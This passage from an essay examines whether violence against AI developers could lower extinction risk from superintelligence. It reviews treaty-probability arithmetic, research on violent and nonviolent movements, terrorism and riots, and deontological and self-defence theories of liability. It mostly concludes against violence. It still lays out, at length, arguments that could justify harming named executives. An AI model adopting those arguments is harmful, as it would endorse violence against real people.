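A more serious objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that violence could lower the risk by slowing AI development, even without stopping it. If governments might agree on a treaty, or researchers might discover how to control superintelligence, extra time makes it more likely that they succeed before anyone builds it.

One commenter on his essay argued that local efforts in general can help. If Google's AI laboratory shut down, and Google had been on course to reach superintelligence first, the world might gain months to pass laws or make technical breakthroughs. The commenter added that local successes could add up and encourage other places to follow. Another commenter replied that some local efforts help build a coalition powerful enough to act globally, while others, including political violence, make that harder.

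An attack that delayed superintelligence could still reduce the chance of a treaty to stop it in time. Suppose superintelligence is 36 months away and each month brings a 1% chance of such a treaty. The chance of a treaty in time is then about 30.4%. An attack that caused a two-month delay and had no other effect would raise this to 31.7%. But suppose the attack also made governments a little less willing to listen to people who fear extinction, so that the monthly chance fell to 0.9%. The chance of a treaty in time would then drop to 29.1% despite the delay. A fall in the monthly chance to about 0.95% would be enough to cancel the whole benefit of the delay.

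The objection is stronger the closer superintelligence is. If it were only six months away, the monthly chance of a treaty would have to fall by about a quarter to cancel a two-month delay. But governments would have to reach an agreement very quickly, which would require them to trust one another and their advisers, and an attack then could do unusually severe damage to that trust.

Two months is also a generous estimate. The commenter's example was the closure of a laboratory, a far bigger event than the attack on Altman's home. Even then, the delay would last only until the second-place company caught up with where the leader would have been.

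The other hope is that researchers would use the extra time to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Many of them work at the AI companies, as Hubinger's team does at Anthropic, so an attack on a company could interrupt their safety research. If companies responded by sharing less of that research, people elsewhere would also find it harder to build on.

Violence could raise the risk even if it caused a long delay. In the LessWrong discussion *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, one respondent accepted that driving all AI research underground would slow it down, but thought it would also practically guarantee an uncoordinated race to superintelligence. Another imagined a long conflict like the Troubles in Northern Ireland, in which both sides would build AI weapons to gain an advantage without bothering to make them safe. A delay helps only if people can use the extra time, and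 negotiating a treaty would be difficult in either scenario.

The early donor to Yudkowsky's institute who commented on nablatheta's post described a bleaker case, in which violence could at most give people another month or two of normal life with their families. The objection that an attack would make a treaty less likely does not address this case, because the donor assumed that a treaty already had no chance.

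The sum would then have to count extra months of life instead of a lower risk of extinction. A month of life for eight billion people is still an enormous stake, but the attack could gain or lose time just as it could lower or raise the risk. It would gain almost nothing if the industry quickly replaced what it lost, and it would leave people with less time than before if frightened executives rushed to finish. The donor's case also requires near certainty that every peaceful effort will fail, which is a much stronger belief than a high p(doom).

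### Comparing violence with lawful action

Showing that an attack had a positive expected value would not be enough, because premise 3 is that no less harmful act would do as well. The believer would also have to show that violence would work better than the best lawful option. Money, time and public goodwill used for violence are not available for lawful efforts, and an attack could ruin lawful campaigns run by people who had nothing to do with it.

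Lawful opposition has already caused large-scale delays. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opponents in the United States blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. Few of these opponents were trying to prevent extinction. One resident complained that consumers end up paying for the infrastructure improvements that data centres need.

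By Yudkowsky's reasoning, these victories may do little to stop superintelligence, since a developer who loses in one place has plenty of land to try elsewhere. The figures therefore don't prove that lawful protest has lowered the risk. But someone who believes that any delay helps has to count lawful delays too, and hundreds of groups achieved these by working openly, without a campaign of terror to turn the public against them.

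Supporters of violence might answer that it does more than cause delays. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that terrorism also draws attention to a cause and frightens people into changing their behaviour. But the commenter thought that destructive acts make the future so much less predictable that a reasonable person would almost never choose them, and that lasting treaties need constructive work.

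Lawful acts can also attract attention. Axios reported that Coxon's resignation post from Anthropic drew more than 110 million views, and that it became far more explosive when Hubinger publicly backed the warning. The debate that followed was about whether AI might kill everyone, whereas much of the debate after the attack on Altman's home was about whether people who say so are dangerous. Views don't necessarily lead to laws, but a campaigner who wants the public to think about extinction would surely prefer the kind of attention Coxon's post received.

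People who believe the risk is high and have lost hope of persuading governments sometimes imagine violence on a much larger scale. *Taking political violence seriously* concludes that any violence large enough to matter would be harder to bring about than a global ban on superintelligence. It expresses uncertainty about whether a ban is the right goal, but notes that people can work towards one openly and through smaller laws. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that a violent movement would end up fighting the American and Chinese militaries, and those of any other country that wanted to protect its AI industry, and that winning over legislators would be much easier.

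Yudkowsky gives a small example of what persuasion can do. The supporters of a proposed American ban on new data centres, which would last until sensible regulations were in place, asked for his opinion. He told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a provision against exporting advanced AI chips to countries without similar rules. The change addressed the weakness he had pointed out, though he isn't certain that his comment prompted it, and the proposal would still fall well short of the worldwide ban he wants.

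## What research on political violence has found

Yudkowsky also appeals to history, writing in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that, according to statistics, movements with nonviolent doctrines are more likely to reach their stated goals, especially in countries with functioning police. One reader replied that the American revolutionaries and the founders of the Soviet Union both took up arms and won. Both sides can list examples like these, so researchers have tried to count successes and failures systematically and to measure how the public reacts to violence. Their results mostly count against violence as a tactic, though less firmly than Yudkowsky suggests, and few of them concern anything like an attack on a technology company.

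### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

The best-known statistics come from *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth. They gathered data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns, using methods such as strikes, boycotts and mass protests, succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. A campaign counted as a success if it had a discernible effect on the outcome and its stated objective was achieved within two years of its end.

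Stephan and Chenoweth attribute the higher success rate of nonviolent campaigns mainly to participation and legitimacy. More people will join a boycott than a guerrilla army, and a government that shoots unarmed protesters risks losing support at home and abroad. Officials are also more willing to bargain with opponents who are not killing their colleagues. Contrary to Stephan and Chenoweth's prediction, nonviolent methods did not make soldiers and police significantly more likely to defect.

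Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win* (2026) describes research led by Ilker Kalin in which nonviolent movements tended to succeed sooner and more often than violent ones. The finding on speed is relevant to someone who favours violence because time is short, since they might expect it to work faster.

Critics object to how the original data classify campaigns. Most of the violent cases come from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims about the empirical success* (2025) quotes Ben Case, who has written a book about street protest, pointing out that the data compare armed struggle with civilian struggle. The data contain no measure of riots, vandalism or sabotage, and a mainly peaceful campaign could count as nonviolent even if some of its supporters rioted. The 53% and 26% figures therefore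 can't show whether a little violence helps or harms a mostly peaceful movement.

The data may also leave out failed nonviolent campaigns. An insurgency that kills thousands gets recorded even if it fails, whereas few people outside the country may ever hear of a peaceful movement that the police break up in its first month. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the major limitation of their study. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) describes one attempt to find the missing cases, in which the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq identified 13 overlooked campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth acknowledged some omissions but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for inclusion.

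Unrecorded failures probably don't explain the whole gap. The data contain 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns, of which about 56 succeeded. That success rate would fall to 26% only if the researchers had missed roughly 110 failures, which is more than the total number of nonviolent campaigns they recorded.

A simple comparison of success rates can also mislead because peaceful movements may be more common where the government is already weak or fairly democratic, so they might have succeeded more often whatever methods they used. Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which has the same title as their article, used statistical models to adjust for such differences. Dworschak reran the eight main models. In three of them, nonviolence by itself had no statistically significant effect, meaning that chance could easily have produced the difference. The book's table had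 marked these results as highly significant, but a footnote explained that this referred to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together. The two most detailed models used only 134 campaigns, and Dworschak found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result.

Convergence's *Magic Number* notes that the advantage of nonviolence in these data depends on the size of the movement, which makes the findings harder to interpret. If nonviolence works by attracting more people, comparing violent and nonviolent campaigns of equal size hides its main benefit, so an insignificant result is weaker evidence against nonviolence than it looks. The dependence on size also means that a small movement gains little from being peaceful unless it grows much larger.

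Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reported that the book had misstated some results and that others changed under modest and reasonable changes to the models. They concluded that the data provide no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but added that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they released a working paper, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong", which is listed on the *Data Projects* page of Chenoweth's website.

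Even if nonviolence worked better than violence over the last century, it does not guarantee success now. According to the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, the Harvard group where Chenoweth works, about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. The advantage of nonviolence may also depend on who is protesting. Inkstick's *The Limits of Non-Violence, Part I* reports that the political scientists Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts found an advantage of roughly 20% for movements drawn from a country's dominant ethnic group and none for those drawn from ethnic minorities.

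### The record of terrorist groups

An arson attack or assassination by a few people resembles terrorism more than it resembles a civil war. "Why Terrorism Does Not Work" (Abrahms, 2006) compares the stated goals of the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 with what they achieved. The groups achieved three of their 42 policy objectives, a success rate of 7%. Two of the successes were by the Lebanese group Hezbollah, which drove out foreign peacekeepers in 1984 and Israeli forces in 2000. The third was by the Tamil Tigers, who won control of part of Sri Lanka. Including four cases of limited progress raises the rate to 17%. Abrahms cites a success rate of 34% for economic sanctions, which most scholars consider a weak tool.

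In Abrahms's count, groups that wanted territory succeeded in three of eight cases. All 22 attempts to transform or destroy a society failed, as did all nine attempts at something else, such as breaking off relations between two countries. But Abrahms thinks the choice of target mattered more than the kind of objective. All three successes belonged to groups that mostly attacked soldiers, diplomats and police. Groups that mostly attacked civilians never achieved an objective, although they made limited progress on three.

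His explanation is that people infer attackers' goals from the effects of their attacks. When a group kills civilians, the public concludes that the group wants to destroy their society, even if its actual demand is modest, and governments refuse to make concessions to such an enemy. If he is right, someone who attacked an AI company to win support for one specific law could convince the public that the attacker opposed modern life altogether.

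Abrahms challenged the view, common among scholars at the time, that terrorism is an effective way to win policy changes. Robert Pape had linked six of eleven suicide terrorism campaigns to significant policy changes by the countries they attacked. Abrahms replied that ten of the eleven had targeted the same three countries, and that Pape had counted temporary or partial concessions as victories.

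He also excluded intermediate goals such as publicity from his count, though he accepted that terrorism often achieves them. For example, eighteen months after Palestinian terrorists killed eleven Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics, the United Nations invited Yasser Arafat to address its General Assembly. An attacker who only wanted people to talk about AI might succeed, but the publicity would reduce the risk of extinction only if it changed what governments or companies did.

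### Successful violence under another name

People can stop calling violent groups terrorists once they win. A post by nablatheta says that terrorism is empirically ineffective, and a commenter called this one of the worst arguments on the planet, because people later remember successful terrorists as liberators. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* made the same objection, adding that violent revolutionaries who win write the history books, where they hide or justify what they did, and that every government has an interest in telling its opponents that bombs don't work.

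The objection is a serious problem for the 7% figure. Abrahms chose the State Department's list to avoid picking famous victories, but every group on it was still active after 2001. A group that had won in 1960 and become the government would not appear, so his sample excludes the cases the commenters have in mind.

The campaign data include armed movements regardless of what people call them now, so this problem affects them much less. Those movements won about a quarter of the time. Some critics think this figure is too low. The political scientist Alexei Anisin argues that the data omit many successful violent revolutions as well as failed peaceful ones.

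Still, the victories that people relabel as liberation were mostly won by armies and mass movements. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that his claim was about states with functioning police, which excludes Russia in 1917. The same reader thought that nearly all recent civil wars began when governments fired on peaceful protesters. These victories are evidence that large armed movements sometimes defeat weak states, but they provide very little evidence about what an attack on an executive's home in California would achieve.

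The discussion also covered the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s. The reader who raised the relabelling objection noted that many former members now hold prestigious positions, including at universities, and took this as a sign that people in power had approved of what they did. Someone else replied that the bombings should be judged by whether they advanced the group's aims, not by the members' later careers.

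### Riots and elections

Studies of American protest come closer to the AI case, because the protesters wanted policy changes and were trying to influence voters in a democracy. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the 1960s and early 1970s. The blog post *Do violent protests win votes for your cause?* quotes an early version of his findings, in which the Democratic vote share was higher in counties exposed to nonviolent protest and lower in those exposed to violent protest.

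A correlation like this could arise because riots broke out where opinion was already changing. Wasow therefore used rainfall to test whether the riots themselves changed votes. People are less likely to riot in the rain, and which places get unusual rain in a particular week is largely a matter of luck. If places that stayed dry after the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968 later voted differently from places that got wet, the riots are a likely cause. Wasow estimated in a 2020 paper that the violence shifted white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5% and 7.9%, and that it probably decided the 1968 presidential election.

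Dickens (2025) reviews the best studies of protest in *Do Protests Work?* and rates this evidence as medium quality. The rainfall method can go wrong. When Dickens checked a study that used it on the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, he found that the weather in six of nine comparison periods also seemed to predict the vote. Rain in a month without protests cannot have kept protesters at home, so something else probably affected the results, and he excluded the study from his combined estimate. Studies of the conservative Tea Party protests in 2009 and the first Earth Day in 1970 passed similar checks, and both found that peaceful protest had helped the protesters' cause.

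The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Los Angeles, where days of deadly rioting followed a jury's 1992 acquittal of the police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. In a 2019 paper, Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compared local votes on public spending measures before and after the riot. They reported a marked liberal shift, which they attributed to more Black and white voters registering and turning out. Scientific American's *The Problem with Protesting Violence with Violence* recounts that a historian cited this research, and the example of British suffragettes who broke windows, to its writer, who had been promoting Chenoweth's findings.

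Both results could be true. Wasow measured the reaction of white voters across the country, many of whom saw the riots on television and feared disorder. Enos and his colleagues measured the reaction near the riot, in a city where many people shared the rioters' anger at the police. *By Any Means Necessary*, a study of how Black and white Americans judge protest tactics, cites both papers and concludes that research has found no consistent or conclusive evidence of a backlash against disruptive tactics like those associated with Black Lives Matter.

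An attack on an AI executive is less likely to draw sympathy than the Los Angeles riot was. The riot involved thousands of people and followed an injustice that millions had watched on video. An attack over extinction risk would be a response to a future harm that many people doubt will happen.

### Experiments and radical flanks

Experiments can separate a protest's effects from its causes because researchers decide at random who reads about violence. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2018), in *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, gave 800 people a scenario based on clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. They found the kind of backlash that critics of violence predict. Violence made a protest group seem less reasonable, so people identified with it less and supported it less. It also increased support for the group's opponents.

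Milder tactics have produced similar results. *The Activist's Dilemma* describes an experiment in which reading about extreme protests against Donald Trump made people more supportive of him, while reading about moderate protests had no significant effect.

What governments do can differ from the opinions people give researchers about a group, though. Other experiments presented protest scenarios to American citizens, people affiliated with civic organisations and public officials. Violent protests made participants disapprove, but also made them more willing to respond with changes in policy.

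Violence might also help a movement's moderates. In theory, a radical flank, the faction that uses more extreme methods than the rest of the movement, makes everyone else look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in later experiments, published in 2022, with more than 2,700 people who read about the animal rights and climate movements. When one faction used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, people identified more with the moderate faction and supported it more, although its behaviour had not changed. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

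This is probably the best experimental evidence for anyone who thinks an attack could help the cause of AI safety. It suggests that Yudkowsky or a campaign group could seem more moderate after someone else commits a crime. But the participants read about two clearly separate factions. After the attack on Altman's home, critics such as Tan tried hard to persuade the public that there was only one. If they succeeded, the moderates would share the blame instead of benefiting from the contrast.

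Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, found that overall the same 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns did no better when an armed group was fighting for the same cause. The presence of an armed group was associated with lower participation in the peaceful campaign, which was in turn associated with a lower chance of success. The result shares the weaknesses of the underlying data, and some of the armed groups may have formed because the peaceful campaign was already struggling.

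### How far the findings apply to AI

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence have drawn on this research. Members of Stop AI, one of the two campaign groups that faced questions after the April attack, liked to cite Chenoweth and Stephan's book. One campaigner against AI risk thinks nonviolence is generally more effective, but concedes that it is unclear how to apply the findings, because the movements in the data wanted independence or a change of regime rather than a narrower change in policy. The campaigner has a hunch that nonviolence matters even more for AI.

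The campaigns Stephan and Chenoweth studied differ greatly from AI protest. They deliberately left out the American civil rights movement and other social and economic campaigns, which have more in common with AI protest than an independence war does. They also defined a campaign as a continuing series of actions with recognisable leaders, so their data would not include a single attack by one person, however large its consequences. And none of the campaigns they studied needed worldwide agreement, as a ban on superintelligence would, because a revolution only has to succeed in one country.

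Some of the mechanisms probably apply to AI better than the success rates. People working at AI companies can leave, speak out or press their employers to slow down, as Coxon and Hubinger did in different ways. If officials find it easier to side with opponents who aren't threatening their colleagues, engineers may too. Abrahms's account of how people interpret attacks on civilians should also apply, because almost everyone who works in AI is a civilian.

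One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't. The commenter also gave a 40% chance that violent protests backfire. The review covered protests and not uprisings, but the commenter thought the attack on Altman's home was much more like a protest than an uprising. The review is probably the one by Dickens, who gives the same 90% figure for protests.

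These estimates leave a 20% chance that violent protest helps, a 40% chance that it does harm and a 40% chance that it makes little difference. If public support for a cause translates directly into a lower risk of extinction, then a is 0.2 and b is 0.4 in the formula for net expected value, and violence lowers the expected risk only if the benefit when it helps is more than twice the damage when it backfires. This supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, but someone who gives violence a 20% chance of working can't also say that it is as useless as killing puppies to cure cancer.

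The figure for backfiring is also based on less evidence than the figure for peaceful protest. Of the five natural experiments that Dickens examined, only Wasow's concerned violence. Dickens spent little time on violence, explaining that he would advise against it whatever the result, so the review did not thoroughly test whether violence works.

Another commenter suspected publication bias across the whole field, arguing that nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protests work and no reviewer wants to approve one. The commenter also thought that studies of how people react to groups labelled violent miss the successful ones, because those groups frighten people into not using the label. Publication bias is plausible here and hard to measure, but it can't be absolute, since a leading political science journal published the Los Angeles study and the radical flank experiments were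 published too. It is a reason to be slightly less confident in the 80% figure. But the effectiveness premise needs positive evidence that violence works, and unwritten studies don't provide it.

The April 2026 attack could in principle provide a direct test. Yudkowsky writes that futile violence has already harmed the movement against extinction, but he offers no polls or votes to support this. Public concern about extinction was much greater by the autumn, but this doesn't reveal the attack's effect, because Coxon's resignation came in between and concern might have grown even faster without the attack. A useful poll would have asked similar people the same questions about AI regulation just before and just after the news broke. An experiment could instead show a random half of its participants a description of the attack, then ask everyone whether they supported a ban on superintelligence.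 The experiment would capture only first reactions, and the legislators and diplomats who would have to agree on a ban might respond differently.

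## Moral limits on harming some people to save others

If the evidence had instead shown that attacking an AI company would lower the risk of extinction, a believer who still opposed the attack would need a different objection. The most obvious is that premise 4, which says no moral rule forbids the attack, is false. Critics doubt that a rule against the attack would still hold when the alternative is everyone's death.

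### Rules against killing

Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, which judges choices only by their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that consequentialism can even require killing an innocent person. Deontologists think that some choices are wrong however good their results. A moral rule against such a choice is a constraint. The philosopher Robert Nozick called these rules side constraints because they limit how people may pursue their goals, much as the rules of chess forbid moving a rook diagonally however badly a player wants to win.

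Most people accept moral constraints on harming some people to save others in at least some cases, which is why they condemn a surgeon who kills one patient to save five. They also think it wrong to push a large man into the path of a runaway trolley to save five people, yet many of them would pull a lever to divert the trolley towards one person to save the same five. One explanation for the difference is that the surgeon and the pusher need the victim's body to save the others, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty.

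Someone who accepts a constraint against killing can reject assassination whatever their p(doom). A higher p(doom) changes how much good an act might do, but the constraint doesn't depend on that. A person whose estimate rises from 5% to 95% may campaign much harder without becoming any more willing to kill. This combination is no less coherent than wanting the five patients to live while refusing to kill a sixth person to save them, although Camargo called it incoherent.

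Critics of deontology call it paradoxical to forbid a killing that would prevent many others, if killing is so terrible. The usual answer is that each person has a duty not to kill, which differs from a duty to minimise the number of killings in the world. Some critics find this self-absorbed, because it seems to let people avoid doing wrong themselves while everyone else suffers.

Other deontologists start from the potential victim's right not to be used merely as a tool for other people's benefit. If companies can easily replace a researcher, as Yudkowsky argues, then killing one would slow the work mainly by terrifying the rest, so the attacker would be using the victim's death as a threat to them.

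### Whether eight billion lives exceed any threshold

A constraint is much harder to defend when breaking it would prevent a catastrophe. In a standard example, a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Many people who would never torture one person to save two think refusing would be absurd in this case.

Alexander (2020), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes the version of threshold deontology defended by the legal philosopher Michael Moore. On this view, nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, once enough lives are at stake.

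Critics' strongest argument is that if harming an innocent person becomes permissible once enough lives are at stake, eight billion must surely be enough, even though nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. Someone who thinks the risk of AI extinction is high, and who would allow an innocent person to be tortured to save a city, seems to have no principled objection to killing an executive to save humanity.

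Larry Alexander, a critic of thresholds, asks why a threshold should be set at a thousand lives and not at nine hundred or two thousand. He also points out a strange consequence. If the threshold is a thousand and 999 people are in danger, it might be permissible to endanger one more person, because it would then be permissible to kill someone to save all thousand. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) summarizes his basic worry as the charge that thresholds are arbitrary additions meant to rescue deontology from counterexamples, and replies that this depends on how one understands deontology.

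Alexander's objections don't help the believer answer the critic's argument. Any plausible threshold for overriding the constraint is far below eight billion lives, so its exact position doesn't matter here. Someone who rejects thresholds altogether must either treat the constraint as absolute or become a consequentialist, and a consequentialist has no constraint to appeal to.

Some deontologists think the threshold for justifying a wrong rises with its seriousness, so it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. On this view, it would also take less to justify destroying an empty building than killing someone. Someone who believes the risk is high and relies on the rule against killing therefore needs a further reason to reject sabotage that hurts nobody.

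Absolutists, who think some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, can reject the critic's argument completely, since they hold that no number of lives saved could justify such an act. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which applies almost literally when the danger is extinction. But many people think absolutism must be false because it would require letting everyone die. Elizabeth Anscombe went further than Kant, holding that a truly moral person would not even consider such an act to avert a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats her position as impatience with the question, and it is unlikely to satisfy a frightened person who is already considering such an act.

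A more promising reply accepts the threshold but disputes how uncertain benefits count towards it. In the example of the nuclear device, torture is certain to save the million people. Someone attacking an AI company would have at best a small chance of making a difference. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives and small chances count in proportion to their size. The reduction in extinction risk needed to reach the threshold is then:

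1,000 ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 8 million

If the constraint against killing gives way once a million expected lives are at stake, then in a world of 8 billion people, an act would only have to reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 8,000 to meet the threshold. By the same reasoning, people could kill a politician or a virologist whenever they thought this had a tiny chance of preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic that would kill everyone, so the constraint would protect hardly anyone. To avoid this, a threshold deontologist can require near-certainty that the act will avert the catastrophe, and nobody could be nearly certain that an attack on one company would prevent extinction.

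Requiring near-certainty may be too strict, since many threshold deontologists would presumably allow torture that had a 50% chance of saving a million people. The requirement also permits killing one person to save a thousand for certain, but forbids killing one to lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save eight million lives in expectation. Deontologists have only recently begun to work out how constraints apply when outcomes are uncertain. Requiring only a substantial chance of success would solve the problem with the torture case and still rule out the attacks people have discussed, because their benefits are so doubtful.

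Some consequentialists think a rule, such as one against private violence, is justified if people do better when everyone follows it, even if breaking it would sometimes help. According to nablatheta, the rule against private violence lets a weak person sue a large corporation or the government and win, lets journalists report unwelcome facts, and lets leaders who lose an election step down without fearing execution. The rule also protects people from acting on their own mistakes.

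The best-known objection is that following a rule for the sake of its results makes no sense when breaking it would have better results. The early donor to Yudkowsky's institute raised a version of this in a comment on the post, suggesting that if everyone is about to die, worrying about democratic institutions "has already become irrelevant". Institutions that would have lasted for centuries are worth less if nobody will be alive next year.

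But a rule with an exception for the end of the world would exempt everyone who believed the end was near, including those who were wrong, and many people have been wrong about this. The donor's objection is strongest for someone who knows that the end is near and that violence would help, but a rule for a whole society can't easily pick out that person.

If none of these replies works, the critic has established only premise 4. In Moore's view, consequences determine whether an act is right once the threshold is crossed, so the believer would still have to work out whether the other premises are true.

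### Whether an AI developer is liable to defensive harm

The self-defence argument tries to avoid the constraint altogether. Suppose someone attacks you with a knife out of jealousy and you can survive only by killing him. To justify killing him, you don't need to show that your life is worth more than his or that you are saving many people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), the usual explanation is that he is liable to defensive harm, meaning that he has no right against the force you use. The person on the trolley's side track, by contrast, keeps the right not to be killed, so diverting the trolley requires a much greater good, saving five lives, to override that right.

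If AI developers were like the man with the knife, attacking them might not violate anyone's rights. But most of them presumably believe their work is safe or beneficial, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who poses a threat by mistake is liable. To see what each view implies, suppose the believer's forecast is correct and a developer's work will kill everyone. If the forecast is wrong, the developer poses no such threat and the argument fails.

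On the culpability account, only people who are to blame for a threat are liable. A developer who has carefully considered the evidence and reasonably concluded that the work is safe is not to blame, but a careless one could be. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky describes Elon Musk's plan to build a superintelligence that values truth and will keep humans alive because they help produce truth. Yudkowsky thinks founders like Musk are in charge because they can't be talked out of their optimism. If so, they are sincere, but they could still be to blame for refusing to listen. Executives who put the risk at 10% or more can't claim ignorance, though they may believe that less careful people would take their place.

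At the other extreme, Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks a person who will otherwise violate someone's right not to be killed is liable to be killed, even if they are entirely innocent. In one standard example, the wind blows someone down a well, where they will crush a person trapped at the bottom. Thomson would allow the trapped person to kill the falling person. On this account, a developer's beliefs don't affect whether they are liable.

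McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, takes a position between these two. He thinks people are liable if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they are not to blame for it. His main example is a conscientious driver who keeps the car in good condition but loses control through bad luck and is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver, because the driver chose an activity that carries a small but well-known risk to others. He contrasts the driver with a man whose phone a villain has secretly rigged to set off a bomb. That man is not responsible when he makes a call, because he could not have foreseen any danger.

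An AI executive looks more like the driver. The heads of the leading companies signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, so they can hardly claim the danger was unforeseeable. A junior engineer who has heard only that such fears are science fiction is closer to the man with the phone, though McMahan also counts people as responsible if they should have foreseen a serious risk.

Good intentions, such as hoping to cure cancer, would not necessarily remove a developer's liability. McMahan considers an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident, and doubts that anyone can draw a principled distinction between this driver and one who is going to the shops. On his account, only an objective justification removes liability, and a project that will kill everyone doesn't have one.

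Jonathan Quong, another philosopher of self-defence, would probably disagree. He thinks people become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights that they have. A developer who wrongly thinks that AI is harmless has made a mistake about the danger, not about anyone's rights. David Clark objects that this excuses too many people, because it seems that a mistake about whether an act is dangerous can also make someone liable.

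The self-defence argument is therefore much stronger on McMahan's account than on Quong's. But McMahan also thinks that people who are less responsible are liable to less harm. *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (Bazargan 2014) proposes multiplying the harm that a person risks causing by their degree of responsibility. Someone who threatens one life but is only slightly responsible is then liable to much less than death, and any further harm to them has to be justified as the lesser evil. With eight billion lives at stake, even a tiny degree of responsibility might make someone liable to death, but only if it is right to add up the threats to all those people.

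It is also unclear how much any one employee contributes. Several philosophers think that civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to lethal force, which suggests that most of the thousands of people who work on AI are not liable either. Others point to cases in which small contributors seem liable. In one, 110 people each pour a litre of water into a bath to help a villain drown someone, though 100 litres would be enough. No one person's litre makes a difference, but it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of them if that is the only way to escape. The case supports the critic on liability, but it assumes that killing one helper would save the victim.

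An attack on a developer would come long before the harm it was meant to prevent. Alexander (2011) points out in *Self-Defense* that self-defence always comes before the act it is meant to stop, yet almost nobody writing about it says how probable that act must be. A p(doom) estimate would matter here, but the philosophy of self-defence has no agreed threshold to compare it with. A person who attacked a developer because of a false forecast would also pose an unjust threat, and by McMahan's reasoning could be liable to defensive harm.

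### Necessity and proportionality

Even if a person is liable to defensive harm, not every kind of force against them is permissible. The harm must be both necessary and proportionate to the good it does. Harm that fails either test can't be justified as self-defence, however strong the rest of the case is.

Proportionality is the easier condition for the critic to meet. Killing someone to avoid a slap would be disproportionate, but killing one liable person is plainly proportionate if the attack really would save eight billion lives. Harm to bystanders has to meet a stricter standard because they keep all their rights. An arson attack might endanger cleaners, neighbours or the developer's children, and the good it achieved would have to be much greater than the harm to them.

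The purpose of the attack could matter too. McMahan suggests elsewhere that a person may be liable to more harm when it stops them from posing a threat than when it uses them as a means. If so, an attack meant to frighten other researchers is harder to justify than one that directly stops a threat.

If one attacker's life also counts for little against an innocent victim's, as the theory implies, it is hard to explain why the same wouldn't be true of a hundred attackers, or ten thousand. Philosophers have proposed several limits on how many attackers may be killed, but none is generally accepted. Someone who claims that every AI developer is liable would have to explain why the critic's argument permits killing one developer but not many.

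Necessity is much harder to show, because it requires comparing the act with every other available option and how likely each is to work. Suppose killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim. Killing him may count as necessary if breaking his arm has only a 10% chance of saving the victim, but it may not if breaking his arm has a 70% chance. Who suffers the harm also matters. McMahan argues in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that a victim should sometimes choose the more harmful option if the harm falls on a liable attacker instead of an innocent bystander.

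An attack can't be necessary if it is less likely to stop AI development than lawful efforts are, even if those efforts have a low chance of success. Some philosophers also think that judging whether a harm is necessary requires comparing it with other ways of doing equal good. If a person has time to save only one of two strangers, and can save the first only by killing someone but the second by making a loud noise, there is reason to save the second. On this view, someone determined to save lives would also have to consider causes other than AI.

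Philosophers disagree about whether an attacker can be liable to unnecessary force. Internalists say that the attacker isn't liable to it, so using it violates the attacker's rights. Externalists say that the attacker may still be liable, because liability depends on what the attacker has done and not on what else the victim could do. *Should You Stand Your Ground*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that externalists still accept that necessity limits what is permissible overall. On either view, it would be wrong to harm a developer when a less harmful option would work as well.

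### Hopeless resistance

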